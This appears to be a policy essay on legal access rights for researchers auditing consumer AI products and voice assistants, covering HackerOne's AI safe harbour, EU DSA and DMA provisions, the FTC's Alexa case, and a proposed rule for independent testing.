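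HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organizations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It covers tests of how AI systems behave, including unintended outputs and attempts to get past safeguards. A separate safe harbour covers conventional security research, and a company can adopt either or both. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company can't decide alone that research was in bad faith or withdraw the protection retroactively, which fixes the main weakness in the older promises.

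Adoption of the safe harbour is voluntary, however, and doesn't change which products a programme covers, so a company could adopt it and leave its voice assistant out. HackerOne's guidance lists General Motors and the US Postal Service among the organizations that protect security researchers, but no adopters of the AI version. CyberScoop reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own programmes.

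Even if Amazon promised not to sue, anyone testing Alexa skills would still face some risk, because the promise wouldn't bind the developers who own the skills. Companies that adopt HackerOne's version of such a promise also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorized work.

### Two rights of access in European law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services in the European Union and places additional duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. Article 40 requires these large services to give researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list harm to children's rights, elections, public health and the protection of personal data among these risks. Much of the research on voice assistants would fit one of these categories.

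Article 40(12) covers data that is publicly accessible on the service. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and collect only what the project needs. They don't have to work for a university, so researchers at a nonprofit can qualify.

Article 40(4) covers internal data and has stricter conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organization and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and they came into force on 29 October. They give the regulator 80 working days to request the data from the platform or explain a refusal. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger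 security or trade secrets (Prighter, *Article 40 Data access and scrutiny*).

Google updated Gemini for Home twice in November 2026 alone, so a procedure that takes four or five months is too slow to check a fault in the current version. Researchers could still use it to find out how a company has stored recordings over several years.

### The decision against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the Commission's reasons. X had rejected applicants because they lived outside the EU or had no institutional affiliation, although Article 40(12) requires neither EU residence nor affiliation. In May 2024 X accepted only 4.7 per cent of applications. Three employees handled applications part-time.

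X's terms also prohibited scraping. The Commission found that a contractual ban on independently collecting public data was "in direct contradiction with Art. 40.12". It also concluded that eligible researchers don't need advance permission. If X blocks them, they may have to show that they qualify before continuing.

The Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) explains that X will provide free access and that its terms will no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its provisions for an audit. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out another weakness, which is that X has promised to remove a contractual ban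 but not to refrain from blocking scrapers technically.

Their own research shows why independent collection is valuable. They used test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections and recorded everything the platforms sent to those accounts. They then searched for the same posts using the companies' official research tools. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts sent to the accounts. TikTok's tool supplied 32 of the 186 data fields its website sent to a browser. Researchers with only official access could not have measured what was missing.

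### Does the law cover ChatGPT or Alexa?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service on a list of 28.

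The decision may not cover every ChatGPT conversation. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users there, and that the chat function doesn't always search the web. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messages, and it might similarly include ChatGPT's search but not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of the chat function as a "related system".

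It is also unclear whether Article 40(12) allows a researcher to question ChatGPT with a script. Unlike a post on X, a ChatGPT answer doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and normally only that user sees it, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't publicly accessible data. But anyone can open ChatGPT and ask the same question. In *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Daphne Keller argues for a broad definition, under which a login that anyone can obtain would not necessarily make data private. She also argues that platforms can't cancel a legal duty by rewriting their terms. If regulators take the same view of generated answers, OpenAI could no longer hold eligible researchers in this area to its ban on automatically extracting output.

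No voice assistant is on the list, although the DSA's definition of a search engine expressly includes voice searches. An assistant that can search the whole web might qualify if it had enough users in the EU. Google Search is already on the list, and the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Google Search's listing doesn't give researchers an equivalent right to test Gemini for Home, even if the two products share some technology.

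Skill listings are a more promising case. Amazon's online store is on the list, and Amazon has published skill descriptions on its national shopping sites. Researchers studying risks to children's privacy could argue that these pages are public data on a regulated platform, so Article 40(12) overrides Amazon's ban on robots. This argument covers crawling the pages but not interacting with the skills.

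### Virtual assistants under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can use their power over competitors and customers. It lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate. A company normally qualifies as a "gatekeeper" if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. When the European Commission named the first gatekeepers in September 2023, it listed 22 of their services but no virtual assistants.

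Designating Alexa under the DMA would help researchers only indirectly, because the DMA has no equivalent of Article 40 of the DSA. But it lets users of a designated service authorize someone else to receive their data continuously and free of charge. Volunteers could use this right to share their Alexa histories with a research team, which would not need a script or invented customers. The volunteers would have to consent to sharing sensitive data, and people willing to do so might not be typical users.

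Gatekeepers must also send the Commission an audited description of how they profile consumers, and must publish an overview of it. For an assistant, this could show whether users' requests influence advertising. Other duties mainly benefit competitors. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision lets chatbots with search functions qualify for some of Google's search data, but the right belongs to rival search services, not to people who want to audit Google.

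### What regulators can find in company records

In 2019, American children's advocacy groups tested an Echo Dot made for children. A child told Alexa to remember facts such as a walnut allergy, and an adult then deleted the recordings. The device could still repeat what the child had said. The groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

This black-box test showed that Alexa had kept some information, but it couldn't show what else Amazon held or how many families were affected. In May 2023, after an FTC investigation, the US government sued Amazon, alleging that it kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents deleted the recordings. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled before trial, agreeing to pay $25 million and delete inactive child accounts.

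Outside testers would have struggled to find the transcripts. Monitoring a router's traffic can't show whether Amazon has deleted a file from its servers, and an empty history in the app shows only what Amazon displays to the customer. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions under oath. It can also demand information for a general study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent company, how they test for harm to children.

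The DSA gives European regulators similar powers over the services it covers. Under Article 40(3), they can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. But regulators have limited staff and don't have to publish everything they learn. Four years passed between the advocates' complaint and the Alexa settlement. Outside testers can report a problem much sooner, and regulators can then use their powers to find the cause.

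### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights and internal calculations, which helps them search for rare failures and understand their causes. Outside-the-box access lets them read documents such as training records, source code and the company's own test results. Companies can limit the risk of leaks by having auditors work on company premises or through a controlled interface.

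Their case is partly statistical. If a tester asks an assistant 5,900 questions and hears no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000 (the usual approximation is 3/*n*). On a service that answers a million such questions a day, that rate would mean about 500 dangerous answers daily. An auditor who can see inside the model may be much faster at finding inputs that cause failures than one who has to guess. Black-box tests also make it hard to locate a fault. Longpre and colleagues note that a refusal may come from a filter on the question, the model or the user interface.

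The voice-assistant studies show that many important questions don't require this access. Cheng and colleagues used only Amazon's decisions to show that its reviewers approved skills that broke the rules. Schönherr and colleagues counted accidental activations by watching a light. Iqbal and colleagues inferred that Alexa use affected advertising, and Amazon then improved its disclosures. Researchers also don't need to read a product's code to show that it has given a dangerous answer.

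Casper and colleagues are right that black-box access is insufficient for claims that go beyond observed behaviour. The advertising study couldn't establish how information travelled from Alexa to advertisers, and adding more personas would not have shown what Amazon stored. Inspecting a language model's weights wouldn't have answered those questions either, because the evidence was in databases, contracts and deletion records. For a voice assistant, outside-the-box access, which can include such records, is therefore often more valuable than white-box access.

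Deeper access to the model can't replace testing the finished product, because some faults arise outside the model. A company should be allowed to claim that its assistant is safe for children only if auditors have seen its records and outsiders have tested the speaker.

### What a workable access rule would contain

A rule for consumer AI should apply to the whole product, whether the company calls it a search engine, a chatbot or a voice assistant. Otherwise the right to test a question might depend on whether the assistant searched the web to answer it. The EU's threshold of 45 million users is reasonable for general assistants, but products for children need a much lower one, because a toy like FoloToy's talking bear would never have reached 45 million homes.

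Eligibility should depend on conduct, as it does under Article 40(12). Journalists and nonprofits should qualify if they are independent of the company's competitors, disclose their funding and protect personal data. Paid auditors are a harder case because they have a commercial interest, but they could qualify for projects whose sponsor and full results are public.

For eligible researchers, the rule should override terms that forbid:

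- automated questions, whether typed or spoken, and recordings of the replies;
- test accounts with invented interests;
- observing traffic on the researcher's own network;
- using the replies to train software that scores them.

Researchers still could not place real orders, call emergency services or enter other people's accounts. When testing third-party skills, they should also limit the load on each developer's server and give the developer a chance to respond before naming it.

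Auditors need to be allowed enough exchanges to find uncommon errors. For each project, 6,000 exchanges a week would be enough to test about a hundred questions thoroughly on one speaker. A company that wanted a lower limit should have to show that the test was affecting its service.

Testers also need to avoid special treatment from the company. A team could register its accounts and methods with an independent body, such as a university consortium or regulator, which would keep them confidential until the test ended. If the company closed an account, the body would confirm that it belonged to a registered project, and the company would have to restore it within, say, two working days. The team should then analyse that account separately, because the company would know who was using it. After the study, the company would receive the full list of accounts and could refund advertisers for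 ads shown to them.

The company should label each answer with the version of the assistant that produced it, or at least publish dated records of changes, so that researchers can tell whether results collected two weeks apart come from the same version. For questions about stored recordings or advertising, a regulator should be able to demand the relevant records on a researcher's behalf within a fixed time. The EU's 80 working days would be acceptable for a study of past practices, but an urgent risk to children needs a faster procedure.

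The company should have no veto over publication. If publishing a flaw would help someone attack users, a delay of up to 90 days gives the company time to fix it. Researchers should be able to publish wrong answers from the assistant, such as an incorrect medication dose or voting deadline, immediately, because secrecy doesn't protect users who have already heard them.
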